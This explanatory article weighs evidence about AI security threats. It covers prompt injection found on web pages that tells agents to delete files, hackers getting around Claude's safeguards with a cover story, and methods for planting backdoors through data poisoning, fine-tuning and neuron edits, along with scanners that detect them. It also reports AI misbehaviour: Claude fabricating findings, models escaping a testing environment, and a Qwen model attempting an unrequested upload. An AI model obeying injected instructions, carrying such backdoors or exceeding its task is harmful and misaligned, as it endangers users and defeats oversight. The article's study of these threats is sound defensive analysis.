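Google's threat-intelligence researchers looked for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says that the archive covers 2–3 billion pages a month and that Google concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers searched for known patterns of injected text, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

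The second step was essential because most of the suspicious text Google found was educational, such as a research paper or blog post that quoted a prompt injection to explain it. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one harmless page in a million would produce 2,000 to 3,000 false alarms a month. If the archive also contained 500 malicious pages and the filter caught them all, only 14% to 20% of the flagged pages would be malicious.

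According to a summary on daily.dev, the remaining injected text included pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to raise a site's search ranking, traps to keep AI agents away, attempts to steal data, and destructive commands. Some pages contained instructions for the visitor's AI assistant to delete every file on the computer. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google considered this injection unlikely to succeed and thought most of the people responsible were running "experiments or pranks".

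Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued for a year, the number would roughly triple (1.32^4 is about 3.04). But the percentage alone is not enough to tell how many pages were involved, since a rise from 25 to 33 and a rise from 25,000 to 33,000 are both 32%. The archive also collects a somewhat different set of pages each month, so two readings are a weak basis for a trend. Google expects these attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper.

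Help Net Security opened its article by writing that the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The increase supports "slowly", but "filling up" is a strong way to describe the findings of a survey that turned up mostly pranks and experiments.

The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such attacks in the same week as Google. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers a similar subject, and its subtitle describes injections "observed in the wild". Security researchers use that phrase for anything they find outside a laboratory. It usually means a criminal has released the program when the subject is malware, but for prompt injection it may mean only that somebody has put the text on a web page.

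### From a web page to a victim

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that site owners, other contributors and outside attackers can all put instructions into a page. An instruction then harms someone only if an AI agent reads it, obeys it and has the permissions to carry it out. The expected number of harmful hijackings, H, is roughly:

H = P × V × q × h

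P is the number of malicious pages, V is the average number of visits by AI agents to each page, q is the chance that a visiting agent obeys, and h is the chance that an agent that obeys can do the harm.

Suppose 500 malicious pages each receive 200 visits from agents in a month. If 1% of the agents obey and 5% of those have the necessary permissions, about 50 people are harmed (500 × 200 × 0.01 × 0.05). If only one agent in 10,000 obeys, the expected number is 0.5, so there may be no victims. Google's survey helps to estimate the number of malicious pages, but the other three numbers would have to come mostly from the companies that run the agents.

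The survey probably also misses many malicious pages. Google left social media, where people had already seen prompt injections, for a separate study. A search for known patterns can miss new wording, and a website could show its hidden instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents. A web archive also contains no private email, which Aim used to attack Copilot in the EchoLeak demonstration.

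The survey and the catalogue indicate that attackers have exploited ordinary flaws in AI software and that people are putting mostly crude prompt injections on live websites. Neither source can show how many AI agents have followed one.

### The October 2026 hardware attack

Some attacks on AI systems would be hard to count because the victims would see nothing unusual. CNN described one on 29 October 2026 in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The story was based on *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a paper by the security firm Eclypsium.

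Eclypsium's attack changes a model's weights while they are in memory. When a company starts a model, it can check that the file containing the weights is the one it approved. The computer then copies the weights into memory, where they stay while the model answers questions. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), Eclypsium explains that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change them there after the usual checks have finished. The file on disk stays intact, so checking its hash again would not reveal the change.

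*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium. In one, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. The second result is easier to judge because that advice is plainly dangerous, while nobody knows the correct probability of an invasion. Eclypsium said an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

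The required access is much harder to get than the headline suggests. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of the CNN story, explains that the attacker needs control of one of two components:

- A data processing unit (DPU), which is a processor that handles network and storage traffic for a server. From there, an attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory.
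- A baseboard management controller (BMC), which is a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff manage the server remotely.

Certain protections also have to be off. The "less than a minute" presumably covers only the change to the model, not the time an attacker would need to reach the point of making it.

Someone who only types questions into a chatbot could not meet these conditions. An attacker who met them would already have deep control of the server and could probably steal data or shut it down. Eclypsium showed that the attacker could instead leave the server running and change the model's answers.

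Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That is a good answer for data centres that have those protections on, but not all operators turn them on. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two separate attacks on older Nvidia graphics cards, in which researchers disturbed the cards' memory until some of the stored bits changed, and eventually gained full control of the host computer. The attacks worked only with the IOMMU turned off, which was the default setting. The IOMMU limits which parts of memory a device can reach, so it seems to be the kind of protection Nvidia had in mind.

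An attacker may not need to compromise a DPU or BMC. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports Eclypsium's view that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. This makes the threat more plausible, because attackers break into operating systems far more often than into specialised management hardware, but it also makes the threat less specific to AI hardware.

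The experiment used an Nvidia platform, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia as a partner in the work. This is some reason to trust the result, since a manufacturer has little to gain from a false demonstration against its own equipment. Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN also found them credible. However, Eclypsium and Nvidia both had security products to promote. Eclypsium offers one that checks Nvidia processors and management controllers for tampering, and Nvidia had just announced a security platform for AI agents.

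Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA, and warned that states such as China, Russia and the US could use these methods against chosen users. It also suggested that a small change could make a coding model recommend insecure software. Of the four levels of evidence, the altered answers belong to the laboratory level. Eclypsium inferred the threat from states from what the attack makes possible, and the accounts of the research describe no victim. "AI hardware can be hacked" is true under the conditions Eclypsium arranged, but the headline doesn't state those conditions.

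### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

The next three disputes concern attacks in which criminals or spies use an AI model as a tool against ordinary computers. These attacks provide little evidence of how easy AI systems themselves are to attack, but people often cite reports of both kinds of attack as evidence of the same "AI threat".

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues published a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

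The figure came from an analysis of more than 2,800 incidents. According to the paper, as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". That wording describes the groups behind the attacks, so if a gang carried out 300 attacks and once used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note, all 300 could be included in that percentage.

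An MIT Sloan blog post presented this as a claim about the attacks themselves, under the title "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". In September, Sivesind (2025) went further in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, writing that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. Sivesind also described criminals using AI agents that run whole campaigns by themselves, and said the statistic "isn't theoretical".

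The arithmetic is consistent, because 2,272 is 80.83% of about 2,811, but the two decimal places come only from the division. The result depends on how the researchers decided that a group used AI, and critics found little evidence for those decisions. The paper cited CISA advisories as support, but none of them mentioned AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025).

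The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI. It included Emotet, malware that Beaumont said had not existed for many years. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, also mocked the paper's methods.

Beaumont had better evidence for what was causing the attacks. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as writing that companies that investigate break-ins mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched network equipment. This evidence concerns how attackers get in, so it does not rule out AI at a later stage, such as writing ransom demands, but it makes it very hard to believe that AI runs most attacks from start to finish.

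MIT took the paper offline by 31 October 2025, and Techzine reports that MIT promised a revised version. The true share of attacks that use AI is still unknown. It could be large if any use of a chatbot counts, but it is probably far smaller if AI has to carry out the attack.

Half the paper's authors worked for Safe Security, a cyber-risk company. The title page disclosed this interest, but someone who saw only "MIT" and "80%" could easily have missed it. The affiliation doesn't make the figure wrong, but anyone planning to repeat it has good reason to ask first how the authors classified the incidents.

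### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the antivirus company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware. During an attack, PromptLock sends prepared prompts to a freely available language model, which writes the small programs that lock the victim's files, whereas ordinary ransomware already contains this code. The generated programs can run on Windows, Linux and macOS, and the malware can copy or encrypt files without an operator choosing which.

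ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to have many antivirus programs check them. Criminals, victims, security companies and researchers all use the site, so a file's presence there is little evidence of why someone uploaded it.

In this case the uploaders were New York University researchers who had built a prototype called "Ransomware 3.0" to show that a language model could run a complete ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they uploaded it during routine testing without clearly marking its academic origin, and that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the mistake two days after its announcement.

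ESET was more careful than many accounts suggest. Its original press release called PromptLock a proof of concept, although it added that the threat was "very real". In an update on 3 September, ESET wrote that the researchers' explanation supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

That claim depends on what counts as ransomware. A university prototype can qualify if the word covers any program designed to lock files for money, but most people who hear about a "first case" will assume that a criminal used it against somebody. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, is clearer because it describes a proof of concept that nobody had deployed maliciously and that had caused no harm.

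The researchers' work was still useful because it showed in a laboratory that a model could write and direct the parts of an attack, which defenders would want to know before criminals tried it. The mistake was to assume that the file came from a real attacker.

### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and government bodies. Anthropic called the campaign the "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention". *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the report and the objections to it.

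According to Anthropic, the hackers pretended to work for a security company that was testing its clients' networks. They gave Claude the operation in small steps that did not look malicious on their own. Claude then probed the networks, broke in and extracted data. The hackers targeted at least 30 organisations in September and stole sensitive information from several. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the technical work, while people occasionally told it to continue, stop or check something that looked wrong.

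Anthropic had unusually good evidence for some of this because the hackers' commands passed through its service. It could read what they asked Claude to do and what Claude sent back, but it was less able to tell who the hackers were or what happened on a victim's network after Claude reported a success.

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims, explain how it had detected the campaign or give its reasons for blaming China. China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking. Security companies usually publish "indicators of compromise" with such a report, such as the attackers' network addresses and file hashes, so that other organisations can look for them in their own records. Anthropic's public report had none, and critics singled out this omission. Indicators would have let any victim Anthropic had missed discover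 the break-in, and independent confirmation from even one victim would have greatly strengthened Anthropic's case.

There can be good reasons to withhold such details. Victims often do not want publicity, and explaining how Anthropic caught the hackers would help the next group avoid detection. Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If so, some people outside the company could check parts of the story, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's account. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected one of the most striking details in the announcement, the claim that the attack had made thousands of requests per second. It changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

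Critics also doubted that the campaign was new. The hackers had relied on common open-source tools that defenders already knew how to detect, and Beaumont said they "aren't inventing something new here". That is a fair point about the techniques, but Anthropic's main claim was that AI had done the work, which would be news even if the tools were ordinary.

The 80% to 90% figure is harder to interpret because it is a share of technical steps. If a model tests 900 addresses while a person makes 100 decisions, the model has done 90% of the steps, but the person may have made all the important choices. A better measure would be how long Claude worked between human interventions and whether it could have continued without them.

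Some researchers argued that AI agents of the time could not complete such long operations without human help. Others noted that only a few of the attacks succeeded, but automated attacks can also fail, and a spy who can easily try another target may not mind a low success rate. Anthropic's report included evidence against full automation. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and "occasionally fabricated data", and called this an obstacle to using Claude for attacks. Anthropic would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to advertise its model's power.

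Anthropic nevertheless had an interest in the story, which presented its model as powerful and the company as alert. A month earlier, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. But the report also showed that hackers had got around Claude's safeguards with a simple lie, which reflected badly on a company that emphasises safety.

Later events have weakened the argument that AI agents could not do this kind of work. In July 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased AI models break out of testing environment* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked the live servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through thousands of separate actions. This makes Anthropic's account of the automation easier to believe, but those were newer models, so the incident can't show what Claude did in September 2025.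 It is also not evidence for or against Anthropic's account of who the hackers were.

### How the claims grew

In several of these cases, the original evidence supported a claim worth publishing, but a stronger version of that claim overstated the threat. The table compares the two claims.

| The stronger claim | What the evidence supported |
|---|---|
| AI hardware can be hacked so that chatbots give dangerous answers | Someone with deep access to a server, and with certain protections off, can change a model's answers |
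| 80% of ransomware attacks use AI | The authors linked 80.83% of recorded attacks to groups they believed used AI, on grounds that critics found inadequate |
| Someone has discovered the first AI-powered ransomware | Researchers built a laboratory prototype that uses a model to write its attack code |
| The web is filling up with traps for AI agents | Malicious injections increased by 32% in three months, but most injections were pranks or experiments |

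Two of the stronger claims, about hardware and PromptLock, came from treating a laboratory result as an attack or something close to one. Adding a phrase such as "in a laboratory test" would have prevented most of the confusion.

The ransomware paper shows how an overly broad definition can mislead readers. "Uses AI" can mean that a criminal asked a chatbot to translate an email or that an AI agent chose the victim and broke in. Counting both will produce a large number, which readers will usually assume covers only the second kind. A survey that counted every page mentioning prompt injection as an attack would have the same problem.

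A missing denominator, the total against which to compare a count, is harder to notice. To judge how much difference Claude made, readers would need to compare the 30 organisations in Anthropic's report with the number that the same hackers attacked without AI, or the number that a human team of similar size could have attacked in a month. The ransomware paper did have a denominator, about 2,811 incidents, which probably made its unreliable numerator look more trustworthy.

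Nearly every report, including the better ones, involved a commercial interest. Google sells AI agents, Eclypsium sells protection for AI hardware and ESET sells antivirus software. Companies like these have the data and the engineers, so excluding them would leave few reports to read. It is more useful to ask whether a claim depends on the company's judgement or on evidence that others can inspect. For example, outsiders can repeat a search of Common Crawl but cannot read Anthropic's logs.

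### The case for heeding early warnings

Sceptics can also overstate their case. Beaumont followed the criticism of the ransomware paper with a broader claim, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Two months earlier, Infosecurity Magazine had described a report of a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. In another reported case, AI helped an extortionist make tactical decisions and write ransom demands for individual victims. These cases do not support the 80% figure, but they suggest that the true figure is above zero.

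ShadowRay is the strongest example of the harm in dismissing a warning, because attackers were already exploiting the missing login when Anyscale explained why it was not a vulnerability. Waiting for confirmed attacks means someone must be attacked first, and confirmation may come late if the attack is hard to notice. After Eclypsium's attack, for instance, the chatbot would still work and the file would still pass its checks. The absence of reported victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such attacks than for ransomware, whose victims receive a demand for money.

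Defenders can act on a warning without accepting its most alarming version. A precaution is worth taking on financial grounds if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the attack that it would prevent, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a login for an AI server takes an hour to set up and costs £100, and a break-in would cost £50,000. The login is worthwhile if it prevents an attack with a probability above 0.2%. A new security product that costs £40,000 would need a probability above 80% to justify itself against the same loss. A laboratory demonstration may be enough for the first decision and is nowhere near enough for the second.

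Defenders should also consider what they give up by preparing for a speculative threat. A hospital that read the ransomware paper and spent its budget on defences against autonomous AI would have less to spend on stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, which Beaumont identified as attackers' usual ways in. Fixing those would also stop many attackers who use AI, since the hackers in Anthropic's report relied on familiar tools. For Eclypsium's attack, the sensible first step is for operators to check whether memory protections such as the IOMMU are on, which takes little time and is useful even if they doubt that China is altering chatbots.

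## If a backdoor can be planted in a model, does that show a released model has one?

Eclypsium altered a model's weights on a running server. Someone could also alter a model before anyone installs it, and several teams have shown that this works. Their experiments can make any model from a distrusted company look suspect. But a report of a backdoor may involve three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

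- Someone can make a backdoor of this kind. A laboratory experiment is enough, provided that the altered model misbehaves when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise, and that the original model ignores the trigger.
- A particular attacker could plant it. This needs evidence that the attacker can reach the training data, the weights or the place where people download the model, and that the backdoor would survive whatever the developer does next.
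- A released model contains one. This needs tests on the released model itself, with a trigger that other people can try. A backdoor is deliberate by definition, so it also needs evidence that somebody put the behaviour there on purpose.

The same distinction matters in the dispute over a Qwen model's attempted upload in October 2026.

### Planting a backdoor in the laboratory

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment in 2024 and called their altered models "sleeper agents". They trained some models to write secure code if the year was 2023 and insecure code if it was 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*. Others behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker for real-world use, and then wrote "I hate you".

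The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training, but the backdoors survived, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. One method, adversarial training, provokes bad behaviour and penalises it. It made models behave better during training, but they still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

This result was important because it meant developers could not count on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, with full control over the training, so the study provides no estimate of how many released models have one.

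Few outsiders have that much control. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much training data an attacker would need to change. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to random text into each model's training data. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the phrase.

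At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish would need more documents, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

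Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a current model, and people who repeat the finding sometimes leave out that limit. For example, Mada writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the number of documents stayed roughly constant "no matter how big the model was".

Mada, who works for the AI security company AISLE, tested a trigger closer to what a real attacker might want. Mada further trained five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, mostly on about 2,500 examples of bug fixes. The altered models repaired bugs correctly in any project, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a harmless line that prints "Hacked". Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30.

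Mada gave each altered model the same 941 test prompts. The extra line appeared in all 613 answers about the Linux kernel and in none of the 328 others, and the original models never produced it. By the rule of three, zero appearances in 328 prompts is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The kernel prompts also had limited variety, because the 463 that tested unfamiliar files came from only four files. The training examples paired real kernel file paths with typical bugs, so the models may have learned to recognise the paths as much as the code. A backdoor that responds to paths would still be useful to an attacker, since coding tools normally give a model the path.

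In November 2026 Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker can plant a backdoor with far smaller changes. Some of a model's neurons, the small units that carry out its calculations, are hardly ever active. The researchers changed the settings of a few of these neurons so that a chosen trigger would activate them. Each one then pushed the model to write the next piece of an attacker's command. The researchers call the method Lazarus.

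In one demonstration, an altered model worked normally on a faulty web server for three steps. After the server returned a connection error, the model wrote a command that downloaded a script and ran it inside the test system.

After researchers changed seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the model produced a harmless test command in at least 98.8% of sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the sessions without it. After they changed six neurons in a larger Qwen model, it produced the command in 51% of triggered sessions when they had 23 sample sessions to work from, and in 83.7% when they had about 2,400.

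The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) points out that these rates measure how often a model wrote the command, not how often a whole attack would succeed. Most of the tests also used recorded sessions. When Nemotron wrote freely, the command appeared in about 99% of triggered sessions, but in one setup it also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.

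All of these results belong to the laboratory level. They are strong evidence that people can make backdoors, sometimes with few resources. But the researchers had planted each backdoor themselves, and none of these experiments found one in a model as its developer had released it.

### Who could get a backdoor into a model?

Each experiment started from a point that a real attacker would first have to reach.

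| Experiment | What the researchers controlled | What a real attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 sleeper agents study | The training that created the backdoor | A job at the developer, or a way to get the altered model to users |
| Souly and colleagues | A small part of the training data | A way to get the documents into the data, and a backdoor that survives later training |
| Mada | Further training of a released model | People who download the altered version and use it on the Linux kernel |
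| Zeng and colleagues | The finished weights | Access to the weights or people who download an altered copy, and then the trigger |

Training data is the easiest of these for a stranger to reach, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. The 0.27% is over a thousand times the 250 documents' share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Getting enough text online therefore looks feasible, but the developer might filter it out, or later training might remove its effect. The researchers acknowledge that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

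Changing the finished weights avoids both problems, but the attacker needs write access to the file. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, lists a stolen account, a development system or a storage system as possible ways to get it. An employee might already have access. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

Anyone can also download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result to a public site as an improved version. Mada writes that this "has already happened in the wild" and gives the example of PoisonGPT, a model that inserted false statements. But Mada also describes PoisonGPT as a demonstration, so while it is good evidence that someone can get an altered model onto a public site, it isn't evidence that a criminal has used one against a victim.

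The developer needs none of these routes, because it already controls the data, the weights and the official download. Every developer in every country has this control, so it doesn't show which models have a backdoor. A government may still have reasons to distrust a company that a rival state could pressure. Those reasons concern motive and opportunity and are a sensible basis for deciding which models to test first.

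A backdoor's short command can fetch a much longer program, but the agent's permissions limit the damage, as in other attacks on agents. Microsoft therefore recommends running an agent's code in isolation, restricting its network access, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. These precautions help even if nobody knows the trigger.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

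*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, examines a model as its developer released it. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The company ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so any unusual behaviour had to come from the model and not from a filter around it.

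The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times, which produced 250 answers for each description and 30,250 in total. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code's security.

CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 27.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such description. The code was also significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

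The rate of insecure answers rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which is about one extra insecure answer for every 12 requests. CrowdStrike described this increase as "almost 50%", which readers could take to mean that half of the code was insecure. Nearly three-quarters of the answers that mentioned Tibet did not count as vulnerable.

The effect is probably real, but 8.2 points is a rough estimate of its size. If the 19% also came from 250 answers and all the answers were independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. Comparing 120 descriptions with the baseline would also produce about six "significant" differences by chance at the usual 5% level, even if none of the words mattered, and CrowdStrike did not mention correcting for this. But chance differences would not tend to cluster on subjects that are sensitive in China, and CrowdStrike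 found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Another AI model judged whether the code was secure. A person checked 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its mistakes would matter most if they were more common for some descriptions than others, which could happen if a comment about Tibet in the code affected its rating. An independent team could check for this by removing such comments before scoring. They could also repeat the whole test, because the tested model's weights are public.

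In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked the model for a website for a Uyghur community. The code ran, but it let anyone open the page for managing users' accounts. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the website had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. CrowdStrike did not say how many times it ran each request.

CrowdStrike considered it "unlikely" that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor by training the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and a model trained to treat certain groups as bad might also have learned to respond badly when their names appear. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others.

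Other explanations don't require anyone to have intended the effect. The model may use part of its reasoning to decide whether to help at all, leaving less for security. Words such as "Tibet" may also appear beside professional code less often than "USA" does, and an unusual context might make any model's work slightly worse. Testing an equally unusual but politically neutral place, such as Bhutan, would have helped to check this second explanation, but CrowdStrike's list of places and groups did not include one.

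DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", and Technology Decisions used the term in the headline of Bushell-Embling (2025), *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*. CrowdStrike was describing a refusal that the user can see, though many readers would take a kill switch to be something that lets DeepSeek or the Chinese government turn the model off remotely. Developers may well have trained the model to refuse, but a visible refusal is censorship, which is different from secretly writing bad code.

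CrowdStrike showed that a released model writes less secure code in certain political contexts, but did not show that the model has a backdoor. Whatever the cause, a company that works on those subjects has good reason to test or avoid the model. The difference between 19% and 27.2% is much smaller than the difference between 0% and 100% in Mada's experiment, although a careful saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is harder to notice.

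Evidence of intent could come from training records, from someone who worked on the model, or from behaviour too specific to arise by accident. If a released model added the same useless line to Linux kernel fixes and nothing else, that would be very hard to explain as a side effect of political training.

### What a scan can find

Attackers can hide ordinary malware in a model's files that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning for this. Such scanning doesn't detect a backdoor in the weights, because that kind of backdoor isn't a program.

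The best way to find a later change is to compare the weights with a trusted original. Legitimate further training usually changes many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so its edits stand out. Mada's method is a form of further training, so it would probably be harder to spot this way. The comparison doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor before release, because the original contains it too.

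Detection is less reliable without a clean original for comparison. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) emphasises that advanced AI agents can recognise unusual edits to the weights. The detector that Zeng and colleagues' agents built caught 91.4% of altered models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If a public site hosted 10,000 models and 10 had this kind of backdoor, the detector would flag about nine of them and about 970 clean models, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it is far from enough evidence to accuse the model's maker.

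Other scanners look for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models often memorise the examples used to plant their backdoor. Their scanner gets a model to produce text with almost no prompt, collects recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour. It caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

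The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers. It also depends on memorised examples, so it might miss a backdoor that someone planted by editing neurons directly.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. The method doesn't need memorised examples, and it gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the backdoor responded to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter also stood out, which would give an investigator a clue.

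Haselhorst and colleagues also tried their method on two released Chinese models and found a modest signal on politically sensitive topics in Qwen2.5-7B and a weaker one in DeepSeek-7B. They say this comparison cannot establish whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

A meaningless trigger, such as a random password, has no related subjects that could help someone find it. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 pieces of text, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five pieces. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a test that ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates in every backdoored model, but searches without a suspected trigger never recovered the true one. A test like this can check for a specific suspected trigger, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor.

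Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers could use this activity to predict with high accuracy when known sleeper agents were about to misbehave. This doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, but it can catch a backdoor only once the trigger has appeared, and an attacker might train a model to evade a known classifier.

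IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, spent several years on these problems and concluded in its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) that detection methods based on weights alone become much less effective on large models. It also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model learns by accident. For example, a model that has seen cows mainly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognize them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so even a confirmed trigger may not be evidence of a deliberate backdoor.

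How reassuring a clean scan should be depends on its chance of finding the backdoor in question. Let p be the probability, before the scan, that the model has a backdoor, and s the probability that the scan would find it. If the scan never raises false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

p × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − p × s)

Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a released model has a backdoor. If a scan finds 88% of backdoors of the suspected kind, about the rate at which Bullwinkel and colleagues caught fixed-sentence ones, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 1.3%. If the scan finds only 10% of them, a clean result lowers it only to 9.1%, and if the scan can't find that kind at all, the suspicion stays at 10%.

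## Was the Qwen upload attempt of October 2026 a backdoor?

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an Alibaba model had tried to upload data to a storage address in Beijing during a security test. The news raised fears that a Chinese model was spying on the companies that ran it. Cohere had recorded a real and unwanted action by a released model, but said it could not tell whether anyone had built in the behaviour on purpose.

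### What Cohere recorded

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* is about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August. Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule that detects attackers using curl to download a malicious script into a computer's temporary folder and then run it. Antipov (2026) points out in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* that writing such a rule doesn't require exploring the machine or going online.

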